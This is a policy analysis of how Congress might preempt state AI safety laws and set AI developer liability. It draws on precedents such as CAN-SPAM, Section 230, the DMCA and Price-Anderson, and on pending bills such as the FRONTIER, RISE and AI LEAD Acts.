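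The theory explains who asks for a federal law better than it explains whether one passes. DeShazo and Freeman applied it to climate change, where states had begun to limit greenhouse gases. Industry wanted a uniform federal ceiling, and environmentalists wanted federal action because a few states could do little about a global problem. DeShazo and Freeman called this overlap a "regulatory sweet spot" and expected Congress to soon create a national cap on emissions with tradable permits. The House passed a bill to do so in 2009, which would have suspended state caps for six years, but the Senate never voted on it.

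Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, explains the failure of a national carbon limit by counting which states would have gained. In 1970, older industrial states supported national air standards partly because the standards raised costs in less developed states that competed with them for factories. A carbon limit would have favored the minority of states that rely heavily on hydroelectric and nuclear power and hurt the majority that burn coal and gas. The theory is less useful for AI because only a few states have frontier developers, so most members of Congress represent states with little direct economic stake in how strict a federal safety rule is.

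Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when conflicting state laws have started to multiply but are not yet deeply entrenched. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers asked Congress to override a wave of state bills on nutrition labels. The administration of George H.W. Bush was skeptical, and state officials feared weak federal rules. The 1990 law satisfied both by setting tough rules that states could enforce but not change. In 2016, President Obama signed a weak national standard for labeling genetically modified food less than a month after Vermont's stricter standard took effect. No other state had a labeling rule in force, but about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending.

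### What earlier fights produced

Email marketers got one of the clearest wins. More than 35 states had anti-spam laws by late 2003, according to Dorsey (2004), but California's new law was unusually strict. From January 1, 2004, it would have barred marketing messages to anyone in California who had not consented or already done business with the sender. *Spam Gets Canned* (Archie, 2003) describes how marketers lobbied Congress to pass a federal law before that date. The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act in October, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 16. The act lets companies send unsolicited marketing email until the recipient opts out. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers’ Clogged Inboxes* says the act had so much industry support because it overrode state laws.

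The act overrides state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception". That exception could cover much of the spam people receive. The Congressional Research Service (2004) cites a federal sample of 1,000 spam messages in which 66% showed signs of falsity. Honest marketers lost almost nothing by leaving state laws against lying in place, and the act overrode the consent rule they feared. Courts have disagreed about the exception's scope. Orrick (2009) describes a ruling that let plaintiffs use California's law without pleading fraud, while two federal appeals courts read the exception more narrowly.

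The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, securities firms and insurers combine, which the financial industry had wanted for decades. Banks also wanted uniform privacy rules, but they accepted a federal minimum rather than give up the rest of the bill. Financial companies must let customers opt out before sharing customers' data with most unrelated companies, and section 507 preserves state laws that protect people more. In 2003, California used section 507 to require companies to get a customer's consent before sharing.

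A different federal law gave the industry back some of what it had lost. In 1996 Congress had amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act to stop states from regulating several subjects, including how affiliated companies share customer data. That ban was due to expire on January 1, 2004, but Congress made it permanent in December 2003. Federal courts later held that it overrode part of California's new privacy law.

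The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 also began as a temporary measure. It banned states for three years from taxing internet access or imposing taxes that singled out online commerce, though states that already taxed access could continue. Congress extended the ban in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003 and restored it retroactively in December 2004. It extended the ban for seven years in 2007 and for several short periods from 2014. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent, and the last exemptions for existing state taxes ended in 2020.

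The bar on state internet taxes is the best precedent for a bar on state AI laws with no federal rule behind it, because Congress did not create a federal internet tax to replace the state ones. But the analogy is weak in one important respect. Anyone who paid for internet access could see the benefit of not being taxed on it, and the states lost revenue, not the power to protect people from harm. Senators risked being blamed for higher bills if they let the tax bar lapse, but they might be praised for letting an AI bar lapse.

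Chemical makers accepted a stronger regulator in exchange for federal limits on state rules. Under a weak 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had restricted only five of the tens of thousands of chemicals already in use, and states had begun to ban some themselves. The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016 lets the agency order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and sets deadlines for reviewing chemicals. It also generally bars states from adding restrictions on a chemical once the EPA has found it safe or issued its own rule, and from imposing most new restrictions during much of the EPA's review.

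Several limits made the trade acceptable to states. The override covers only the uses and risks that the EPA has examined. States keep restrictions they imposed before April 22, 2016, along with older laws such as California's requirement for warnings about toxic chemicals, and they can apply for waivers. A 2013 version of the bill would have blocked new state restrictions much earlier in the process, and several attorneys general objected to it. The House passed the final bill 403–12. States lose power over a chemical at roughly the time the federal government starts to use its own, so most state laws stay in force if the EPA is slow or reluctant to act.

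Two privacy bills offered a similar trade and failed. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 (ADPPA) would have limited the data that companies collect and let people sue. In return, it would have overridden state laws "covered by the provisions of this Act", with a long list of exceptions. A House committee approved it 53–2. Both opponents were California Democrats, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill would not guarantee the protections her state already had. Ten attorneys general asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The House never voted on the bill, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it because she thought its enforcement was too weak.

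Cantwell then negotiated her own version, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 (APRA), with the House committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers. It kept both the override and a right to sue. Its sponsors removed civil-rights protections in June and lost advocates' support without winning over House Republican leaders. The committee canceled its markup shortly before it was due to start. The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws had grown from five to about eighteen since the first bill, so the override would have benefited companies more and required more states to give up their laws.

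Chemical trade groups probably succeeded where those lobbying on privacy failed because state regulation of chemicals was still piecemeal. On privacy, California already had a general law, an agency to enforce it, and a large congressional delegation to defend it. The privacy bills also depended on a right to sue, which many businesses disliked at least as much as the patchwork of state laws.

### What the AI clauses would override

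| Clause | What states could not do | Federal rules offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Enforce most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years | None |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans and audits for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Safety plans, audits, licensed evaluators and emergency orders |
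| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Enforce some AI laws, with the scope unpublished | A duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Set rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, or suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, registered evaluators and court orders against dangerous models |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Replace the federal minimum with weaker rules | A revised FRONTIER Act |

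The ten-year bar was by far the broadest. It would have stopped any state "or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing AI laws, so it covered cities too (New York Law Journal, 2025). Hung (2026) cites Portland's restrictions on facial recognition as a local choice that the bar threatened to override. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the bar, explains that Senator Cruz's first version dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. The center thought his later version, which tied the bar to broadband grants, put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, not only the $500 million that the bill added.

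The bar's legal basis was also uncertain. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate in a field but must also regulate private conduct there. Supporters could reply that the bar gave companies a federal right to operate free of state rules. The 1978 airline law similarly stopped states from regulating fares and routes while Congress was reducing federal control. The Senate struck the AI bar before any court could consider the question.

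The June 2026 draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors expected it to displace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on labeling AI-generated content. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill turned a floor of state legislation into a federal ceiling. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft borrowed many of its safety provisions from those state laws, so companies would still have had many of the same duties.

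Obernolte and Trahan greatly narrowed the override before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but only for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children, and control over their own AI purchases. California's rule on training data would probably survive, since section 9 covers information about training only when it bears on catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could also sue to enforce some federal rules, as states can under the nutrition labeling law.

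The narrower clause still has problems. Section 9 has no expiry date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit. The meaning of "new" is also unclear. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a lawyer for California could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acts isn't new. Judges have long experience with the standard phrase "in addition to, or different from" but would have to interpret "new" from scratch.

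The clause also blocks more state rules than the federal duties would replace. The federal rules apply only to companies above the bill's computing threshold, while section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model. Its incident category covers theft of any model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to report such a theft, and the federal bill would not require it either. Section 9 also does not delay the override until the federal rules are ready, although the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the requirements for safety plans and for licensing evaluators. The bill could fix this the way the chemical law does, by displacing state rules on a subject only when federal ones take effect.

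Anthropic's draft went further than section 9 by also barring states from suspending a dangerous model. The company has promised to revise that part. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were pairing an override of state law with a duty of care and federal power to stop a release. That combination comes closest to the trade made over chemical regulation, because it would give the federal government a power that no state can exercise as effectively.

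Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would turn section 9(b) into a floor that leaves "more protective" state laws in force. The floor would matter most in states that have passed no AI safety law. The main legal uncertainty is who decides which state laws qualify. For example, California might require fewer audits than the federal act but faster incident reports, and a court could compare the two laws as a whole or one duty at a time.

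### Would a single rulebook save $600 billion?

CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, bases most of its $600 billion estimate on a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) multiplies each year's extra output by 17.3%, the usual federal share of GDP, and adds the results to get $561 billion.

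The forecast describes the effect of AI, but CCIA treats all of it as the effect of preemption. That would be correct only if AI would add nothing to GDP without preemption. If state laws would otherwise prevent a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue from preemption is about $56 billion, and if they would prevent a hundredth, it is less than $6 billion. CCIA gives plausible reasons why state laws might slow adoption, such as delayed releases and legal risk, but does not estimate by how much.

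The remaining $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use at professional-services firms by 20%. It multiplies that by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI to get a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

The association's estimates are unstable. Six months earlier, the same economist had calculated a gain of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). In the November version, the estimated saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion, and the estimated tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The changes came from different forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, not from new evidence about state laws.

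Industries have overestimated such costs before. In the 1970s, according to Stanford's account, automotive engineers warned that catalytic converters could add $860 to the price and running costs of a car. A 2004 review of eight studies put the rise in price at no more than half that amount, though the two measures aren't identical. General Motors also told the Senate in 1970 that it did not know how to meet the proposed limits, but it met them a couple of years late.

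CCIA's strongest argument is that a developer usually sells one model everywhere, so the risk of lawsuits in one large state can affect what it offers nationally. Its weakest argument is that conflicting state laws will slow adoption "to a crawl". CCIA's own table shows that Texas, North Dakota and Utah had enacted the most AI laws by July 2025, a combined 32 of the 131, while California had enacted three. The count predates the end of California's session, but it does not support the idea that a few Democratic states are writing the nation's rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states, for example, had banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and a company does not need a different model for each such law.

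States also have an economic argument, which is that rules should vary when people's needs vary. Johnston illustrates it with three states that each have a polluted lake. Cleaning a lake costs $100 and is worth $20 to the first state, $110 to the second and $150 to the third. Left alone, the second and third states clean their lakes and gain $60 between them. A national rule that requires cleaning everywhere costs the first state $80, so the country loses $20. People's needs vary in roughly this way for AI in schools, policing or insurance.

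The example no longer applies when harm crosses state borders. A cyberattack that begins with a model trained in California could hurt people in every state, and California would receive only part of the benefit of preventing it. It might then regulate too little, particularly since the developers employ its residents and pay its taxes. It could also regulate too much, because customers in other states share the cost. The economic case for federal rules is therefore strongest for the most advanced models. Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion, adding that the federal government has more expertise on weapons and national security.

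A federal floor is enough to deal with states that regulate too little, so a ceiling is justified only if some state is likely to regulate too much. Fu and Phillips-Robins ask whether a state has adopted an unusual rule, whether the rule is bad, and whether it is likely to become the national standard. In September 2025 they thought no state AI law met all three conditions. They also warned that a federal rule might not be less burdensome than state rules, because a single regulator can become a bottleneck, as critics say the nuclear power and drug agencies have. States can also act faster than Congress, although that advantage shrinks if Congress gives a federal agency the power to update its rules.

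### Which kind of override is likely

The record below includes every case discussed here in which an industry sought to displace stricter state laws.

| Year | Law or bill | What happened to the override |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Air Quality Act (cars) | Ceiling, with a waiver for California |
| 1990 | Nutrition Labeling and Education Act | Ceiling, with state enforcement |
| 1996 | Fair Credit Reporting Act amendments | Temporary bar, permanent from 2003 |
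| 1998 | Internet Tax Freedom Act | Temporary bar, permanent from 2016 |
| 1999 | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (privacy) | Floor |
| 2003 | CAN-SPAM Act | Ceiling, except for deception |
| 2009 | Climate bill | Bill failed |
| 2016 | Lautenberg Act | Ceiling, one chemical at a time |
| 2016 | Genetically modified food labels | Ceiling |
| 2022 | ADPPA | Bill failed |
| 2024 | APRA | Bill failed |
| 2025 | Ten-year AI bar in the budget bill | Congress struck the clause |
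| 2025 | AI clause for the defense bill | Leaders dropped the clause |

Eight of the thirteen attempts produced a law with some kind of override. Five of those laws contained a ceiling, two a temporary bar and one a floor. The 2025 stablecoin law divides supervision between federal and state regulators in a way that doesn't fit these categories, so the count omits it.

With four possible outcomes, the rule of succession estimates the chance of each as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 4), where *k* is the number of the *n* past laws with that outcome. For the next law, that gives a 50% chance of a ceiling, 25% of a temporary bar, 17% of a floor and 8% of no override.

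These figures are too favorable to industry, because fights that ended in an override are easier to find afterward than laws that left the states alone. For example, the federal health-privacy rules that followed a 1996 statute set a floor that states can exceed, and counting them would change the result. None of the four preemption attempts since 2016 succeeded. Democrats will control the committees that write the next bill, and Trahan has already shifted to supporting a floor.

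| Outcome, if Congress passes an AI safety law by the end of 2028 | From the record | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on some subjects, with no expiry date | 50% | 20% |
| Temporary bar on some state laws | 25% | 25% |
| Floor | 17% | 25% |
| No override | 8% | 30% |

The adjustments are judgment calls, so a five-point difference between two outcomes is not meaningful. A ceiling over nearly all state AI laws, like the one in the 2025 budget bill, is much less likely than any of these outcomes, at perhaps 3%, which is included in the 20%.

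A federal law with no override clause is the most likely outcome by a small margin, because Congress can pass a small law without settling the argument over preemption. A clause that gives a federal agency power to test advanced models could go into a defense bill without mentioning the states. An opinion essay in Fortune (2026) urged Congress not to let preemption derail a needed AI law, and leaving the subject out is one way to follow that advice. Companies would dislike the result, but they would have less reason to fight it than a law that added new federal duties to the state ones. State laws would still be at some risk, because a court could find that one conflicts with the federal act.

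A federal floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, suits the new majority, but the president wants to eliminate state laws and could veto it. Gramm-Leach-Bliley suggests how a floor could still become law. The financial industry accepted stricter state privacy laws because the same act gave it something it wanted more. For AI developers, that could be protection from lawsuits or a guarantee that the government cannot force a model off the market without following set procedures. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act offers a version of that guarantee by making the bill's emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

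The odds of a federal ceiling on state AI rules would rise most if a large state adopted a rule that developers could not meet without changing their models everywhere. Congress acted quickly for marketers and food companies when a state deadline was close. New York's AI law is about to take effect, but it is unlikely to cause the same alarm because it resembles the California law that developers already follow. A serious AI accident would probably increase support for strict federal duties and make members of Congress more reluctant to restrict the states. If the Justice Department persuaded courts to strike down state AI laws, companies would have less need for Congress to act and might stop offering concessions.

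A temporary bar on state laws is the natural compromise between a Democratic Congress and the White House. Some groups on the right have already asked for one. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026), a letter from several organizations, proposed a limited period of preemption while Congress develops a lasting framework. Defenders of state law have good reason to distrust an expiry date, because both temporary bars in the record became permanent. But an expiry date still helps them, because 41 senators could block a renewal, whereas lifting a permanent bar would take 60 votes.

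## Liability: protection from lawsuits and the right to sue

Overriding state AI laws would not stop people from suing AI companies. Someone injured by a product can usually sue its maker under state injury law, which applies even in states without AI laws because judges developed it mostly case by case. Technology companies have often asked Congress for protection from lawsuits, and Congress has usually given them part of what they wanted. AI developers are asking at a worse time, because members of both parties and senior Trump administration officials now want lawsuits to keep developers careful.

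### Silicon Valley against the trial lawyers

In the early 1990s, technology companies complained that lawyers sued them almost automatically when their share prices fell. Young companies have volatile shares, and plaintiffs could cite a chief executive's hopeful forecast as evidence of fraud a few months later. Trial lawyers replied that shareholders had few other remedies against executives who lied. Accounting firms, brokerages and technology companies lobbied together for limits on these lawsuits, and Republicans included such limits in their 1994 campaign platform.

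The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies a safe harbor for forecasts. It applies if the company attached meaningful warnings to the forecast, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. Shareholders must also set out strong evidence of fraud before they can demand internal documents. President Clinton vetoed the bill, objecting that this last requirement was too strict. Congress overrode him within three days, by 319–100 in the House and 68–30 in the Senate. Senator Christopher Dodd, then general chair of the Democratic National Committee, helped lead the override. An early House version went further and would have made many losing plaintiffs pay the winner's legal fees, but the final act only told judges to check for abusive filings.

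Lawyers then took some cases to state courts, where the new limits didn't apply. In 1996 they backed Proposition 211, a California ballot measure that would have made such suits easier. Opponents spent roughly $40 million, much of it from technology companies, and voters rejected the measure by almost three to one. Several executives from that campaign later founded TechNet, one of the associations that now want Congress to override state AI laws. In 1998 Congress barred most class actions (suits on behalf of many people) that used state law to allege fraud in nationally traded shares. State regulators and state pension funds could still sue.

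The coalition was broadest in 1999. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when 1999 became 2000. The US Chamber of Commerce, manufacturers, small-business groups and technology companies such as Intel wanted to limit lawsuits over these failures. Supporters of a liability bill cited estimates of up to $1 trillion in legal costs. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the limits, and the White House threatened a veto. The House passed its version of the bill 236–190 and the Senate passed its version 62–37, both short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

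The sponsors therefore had to bargain. The House bill would have capped punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation for harm, for companies of every size. The final Y2K Act capped them only for businesses with fewer than 50 employees and for individuals of modest wealth. It generally made each defendant pay only its own share of the harm, but let consumers with few assets collect more from the others if one defendant could not pay. Companies got up to 90 days to fix a problem before a customer could sue. The act excluded personal injuries and applied only to failures before 2003. Both chambers passed the compromise by large margins on July 1, 1999. Clinton signed it and said he would not support its provisions in any other context. Few systems failed, so courts rarely had to apply the act.

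These victories all concerned money that investors or customers had lost. When manufacturers sought limits on ordinary product liability suits in 1996, Congress passed a bill, but Clinton vetoed it and the House failed to override the veto. Opponents of that bill could point to people maimed or killed by products. AI developers would face the same difficulty if they asked for protection from injury claims.

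### How judges widened Section 230

Before the internet, the law treated companies that carry other people's words differently from companies that choose what to publish. Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability* that a phone company isn't liable for what callers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints. Online services fit neither category. In 1991 a federal judge compared CompuServe, which did not review its forums, to a bookstore. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud, because Prodigy screened what users wrote. A service that tried to remove offensive posts therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them.

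Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, drafted an amendment to undo the Prodigy ruling. Online services supported it, and the House added it to a telecommunications bill by 420–4 in August 1995. Most of the public argument was about the Senate's ban on indecent material online. Congress enacted both measures in February 1996. The next year the Supreme Court struck down most of the indecency ban and left the Cox–Wyden amendment, now known as Section 230, in force.

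Section 230 bars treating a service as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

A court made the most important expansion of Section 230's protection. In 1995 a prankster posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many threats and complained to the company, but more advertisements appeared. Under older law, a bookstore could be liable for selling a book it knew was defamatory, and Section 230 did not clearly abolish that rule. In 1997 a federal appeals court nevertheless held that the statute barred Zeran's suit, even though America Online had received his complaints. Other courts followed, so a clause written to protect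 services that moderate content came to protect even services that ignored complaints. A researcher coding the outcome would record the clause as "kept", which understates what the industry gained.

AI developers probably cannot rely on Section 230. In 2008 an appeals court held that the law did not protect a roommate-matching website from liability for discriminatory questions it had written itself. Text that a chatbot composes looks more like those questions than like a user's post, and both Cox and Wyden have said that the law does not cover generative AI. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. According to Schneier, a German court took a similar view under German law in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejecting the defense that users could check the answers themselves. If Section 230 does not cover AI developers, they will have to persuade Congress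 to create a new protection, whereas websites in the 2010s were defending one they already had. That puts AI developers in a weaker position, because challengers of existing policy usually lose.

### The copyright trade of 1998

Section 230's exception for intellectual property left online services exposed to copyright suits. Film studios, record companies and publishers wanted Congress to carry out two 1996 treaties, which included protection for digital locks on copyrighted works. Phone companies and online services resisted the treaty bill until it dealt with their liability. Since each side could delay what the other wanted, Senate Judiciary chair Orrin Hatch pressed them to negotiate, and the Senate passed the resulting bill 99–0 in May 1998. It became law that October as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

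Section 512 of the act frees a service that meets certain conditions from paying damages for its users' infringement. These are the main terms for a service that stores users' material.

| Term | What it requires or allows | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat infringers | The service must adopt a policy of closing their accounts and reasonably enforce it | Copyright owners |
| Knowledge | The service must act once it knows of infringement or the infringement is obvious | Copyright owners |
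| Profit | The service may not profit directly from infringement that it can control | Copyright owners |
| Notice and removal | The service must name an agent for complaints and promptly remove material after a valid one | Copyright owners |
| Objection | If a user objects, the service may restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | Users |
| False claims | Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim can owe damages | Users and services |
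| No duty to search | The service need not monitor its site for infringement | Services |

A company that only carries traffic has lighter duties and does not have to remove anything, but it can still lose the safe harbor. In 2018 an appeals court held that the internet provider Cox Communications had lost it because the company had not seriously enforced its policy on repeat infringers.

Both sides have complained about Section 512 ever since, but Congress has never substantially rewritten it. It has lasted partly because a company can check in advance whether it meets most of the conditions, whereas it often learns what "reasonable care" required only after a trial. The trade also depended on a powerful industry on the other side that wanted something specific, the quick removal of particular files. Future victims of an AI accident have no trade association, so trial lawyers, consumer groups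 and safety advocates would have to bargain for them, and they might not accept the same terms.

### How the platforms lost part of their shield

Women sued Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried many advertisements for sex, saying that traffickers had sold them through it when they were minors. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims. The judges said the women had made a persuasive case that Backpage had tailored its site to make trafficking easier, but that the remedy had to come from Congress.

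Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in August 2017 to let victims and state prosecutors take legal action against such sites. The Internet Association, whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, opposed it. The original wording covered knowing conduct "by any means" that assisted trafficking, and companies feared this could reach a site that only knew its service was open to misuse. The sponsors changed it to cover knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating a trafficking violation, and limited state cases to conduct that also broke federal law. The association endorsed the bill on November 3. Earlier that week, congressional committees had questioned executives from Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the 2016 election, so the companies had other reasons to want support in Congress.

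Startup groups and civil liberties organizations still objected to the bill, known as FOSTA. A large platform could afford more moderators and lawyers, but a small one might have to close a whole service, as Craigslist did with its personal ads. FOSTA passed the House 388–25 in February 2018 and the Senate 97–2 in March, with Wyden casting one of the two votes against it. Federal authorities seized Backpage under existing law days before the president signed FOSTA. By early 2021, prosecutors had used FOSTA's main criminal offense only once.

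The Internet Association changed the bill's text, but it was bargaining over how much protection its members would lose. Judging by the votes, it probably could not have stopped the bill for long. Companies are least able to resist such bills when an identifiable group of victims has already lost in court because of the companies' legal protection.

### Nuclear power's liability cap

Congress has also limited liability for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the private insurance, promised up to $500 million more in federal money, and capped total liability at $560 million. A government study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to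 $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap.

Congress later made the companies pay more. In 1966 it required them to waive most legal defenses after a major accident, so victims do not have to prove negligence. From 1975 it replaced the federal money with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor owner would contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The original act was to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for 40 years. No accident has reached the cap. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at a US commercial reactor.

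AI developers could ask for a similar cap, arguing that no insurer will cover a disaster that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument is weaker for AI. The government wanted a nuclear industry, which might not have started without protection, whereas AI developers are already raising enormous sums. Regulators also licensed each reactor, so builders still had a reason to be careful under the cap. If Congress capped AI liability without setting safety rules, it would remove much of developers' financial incentive to be careful.

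### What the AI bills would do

Existing law already applies to some AI harms. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's death, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed. Liability is less clear for AI agents, which act with little supervision. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to attribute to software (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear how courts would divide blame between the company that trained a model and the business that used it.

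The administration has shifted its emphasis on liability. The Fulcrum summarizes recommendations from March 2026 that developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. By autumn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. The March recommendations and Bessent's statement are compatible if developers are liable for what a model does on its own and users are liable for what they tell it to do, but courts will often have trouble separating the two.

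| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Effect on injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, June 2025 (Sen. Lummis, R) | Publish and update documents about a model, and avoid recklessness | Bars many claims over professional use, except for fraud |
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 (Sens. Durbin, D, and Hawley, R) | Take reasonable care and avoid dangerous defects | Adds a federal claim and keeps stronger state protections |
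| Trump America AI Act, March 2026 draft (Sen. Blackburn, R) | Meet a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Probably keeps many claims under general state law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (Reps. Obernolte, R, and Trahan, D) | Publish safety plans and undergo audits | Keeps general state laws that do not target AI developers |
| Senate talks, September 2026 (Sens. Thune, R, Cruz, R, and Klobuchar, D) | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Unsettled, since negotiators published no text |
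| Hawley–Murphy bill, autumn 2026 (Sens. Hawley, R, and Murphy, D) | Put reasonable limits on models' hacking skills | Adds criminal and civil liability for hacking |
| CLAIM Act, October 2026 draft (Rep. Trahan, D) | Pay for harm their agents cause, even if they took care | Makes it easier to sue developers |

Of these, the RISE Act comes closest to the protection a developer would want. Under section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer is immune when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer must publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a model card describing the product's training data, tests and limits. It may withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety from the instructions if it gives written reasons. It must update these documents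 within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. The immunity does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

Senator Cynthia Lummis' office says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity". But the protection isn't limited to claims by a professional's clients. If an engineer relied on faulty AI calculations and a bridge collapsed, a passing driver could sue the engineer but probably not the developer. A developer that makes an update late loses its immunity only if the delay causes the harm. The conditions for immunity are fairly easy to check, as with Section 512, but they require disclosure, not a safer product. VentureBeat predicted in *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list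 training data* that lobbyists would seek broader rights to withhold information and that professional associations would examine how the documents affect their members' own obligations.

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would instead apply product liability law to AI systems across the country. Section 101 would let an injured person sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be strictly liable, even if it had taken all possible care.

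Suppose an agent that manages a shop's accounts sends $80,000 to a fraudster. To win a claim of careless design, the shop would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as requiring a person to approve large transfers, would have reduced the risk. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that it never planned the behavior, because the bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". If the product broke a safety regulation, the court would treat it as defective with respect to the risks that the regulation addressed. Obeying every regulation would help the developer's defense but would not by itself defeat the claim. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative only for careless-design claims, so plaintiffs' lawyers would probably rely on strict liability whenever they could, and judges would have to decide whether the requirement also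 applied to those claims.

The rest of the bill would make suits easier to bring. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue in federal court. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive rights or unreasonably limit their liability. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Federal law would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. A business that used an AI system as intended could usually be dismissed from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay.

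Companies have two strong objections to the Durbin-Hawley bill. It applies to suits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, so developers could not have adjusted their behavior. It also defines AI broadly enough to cover tools that use algorithms to help make decisions, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) points out. The bill has no size threshold, so a two-person company selling forecasting software would face the same rules as OpenAI. Its sponsors emphasized harm to children, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* quotes the argument that Big Tech's time to police itself is over. Durbin and Lummis both leave the Senate in January 2027, so their bills will need new lead sponsors.

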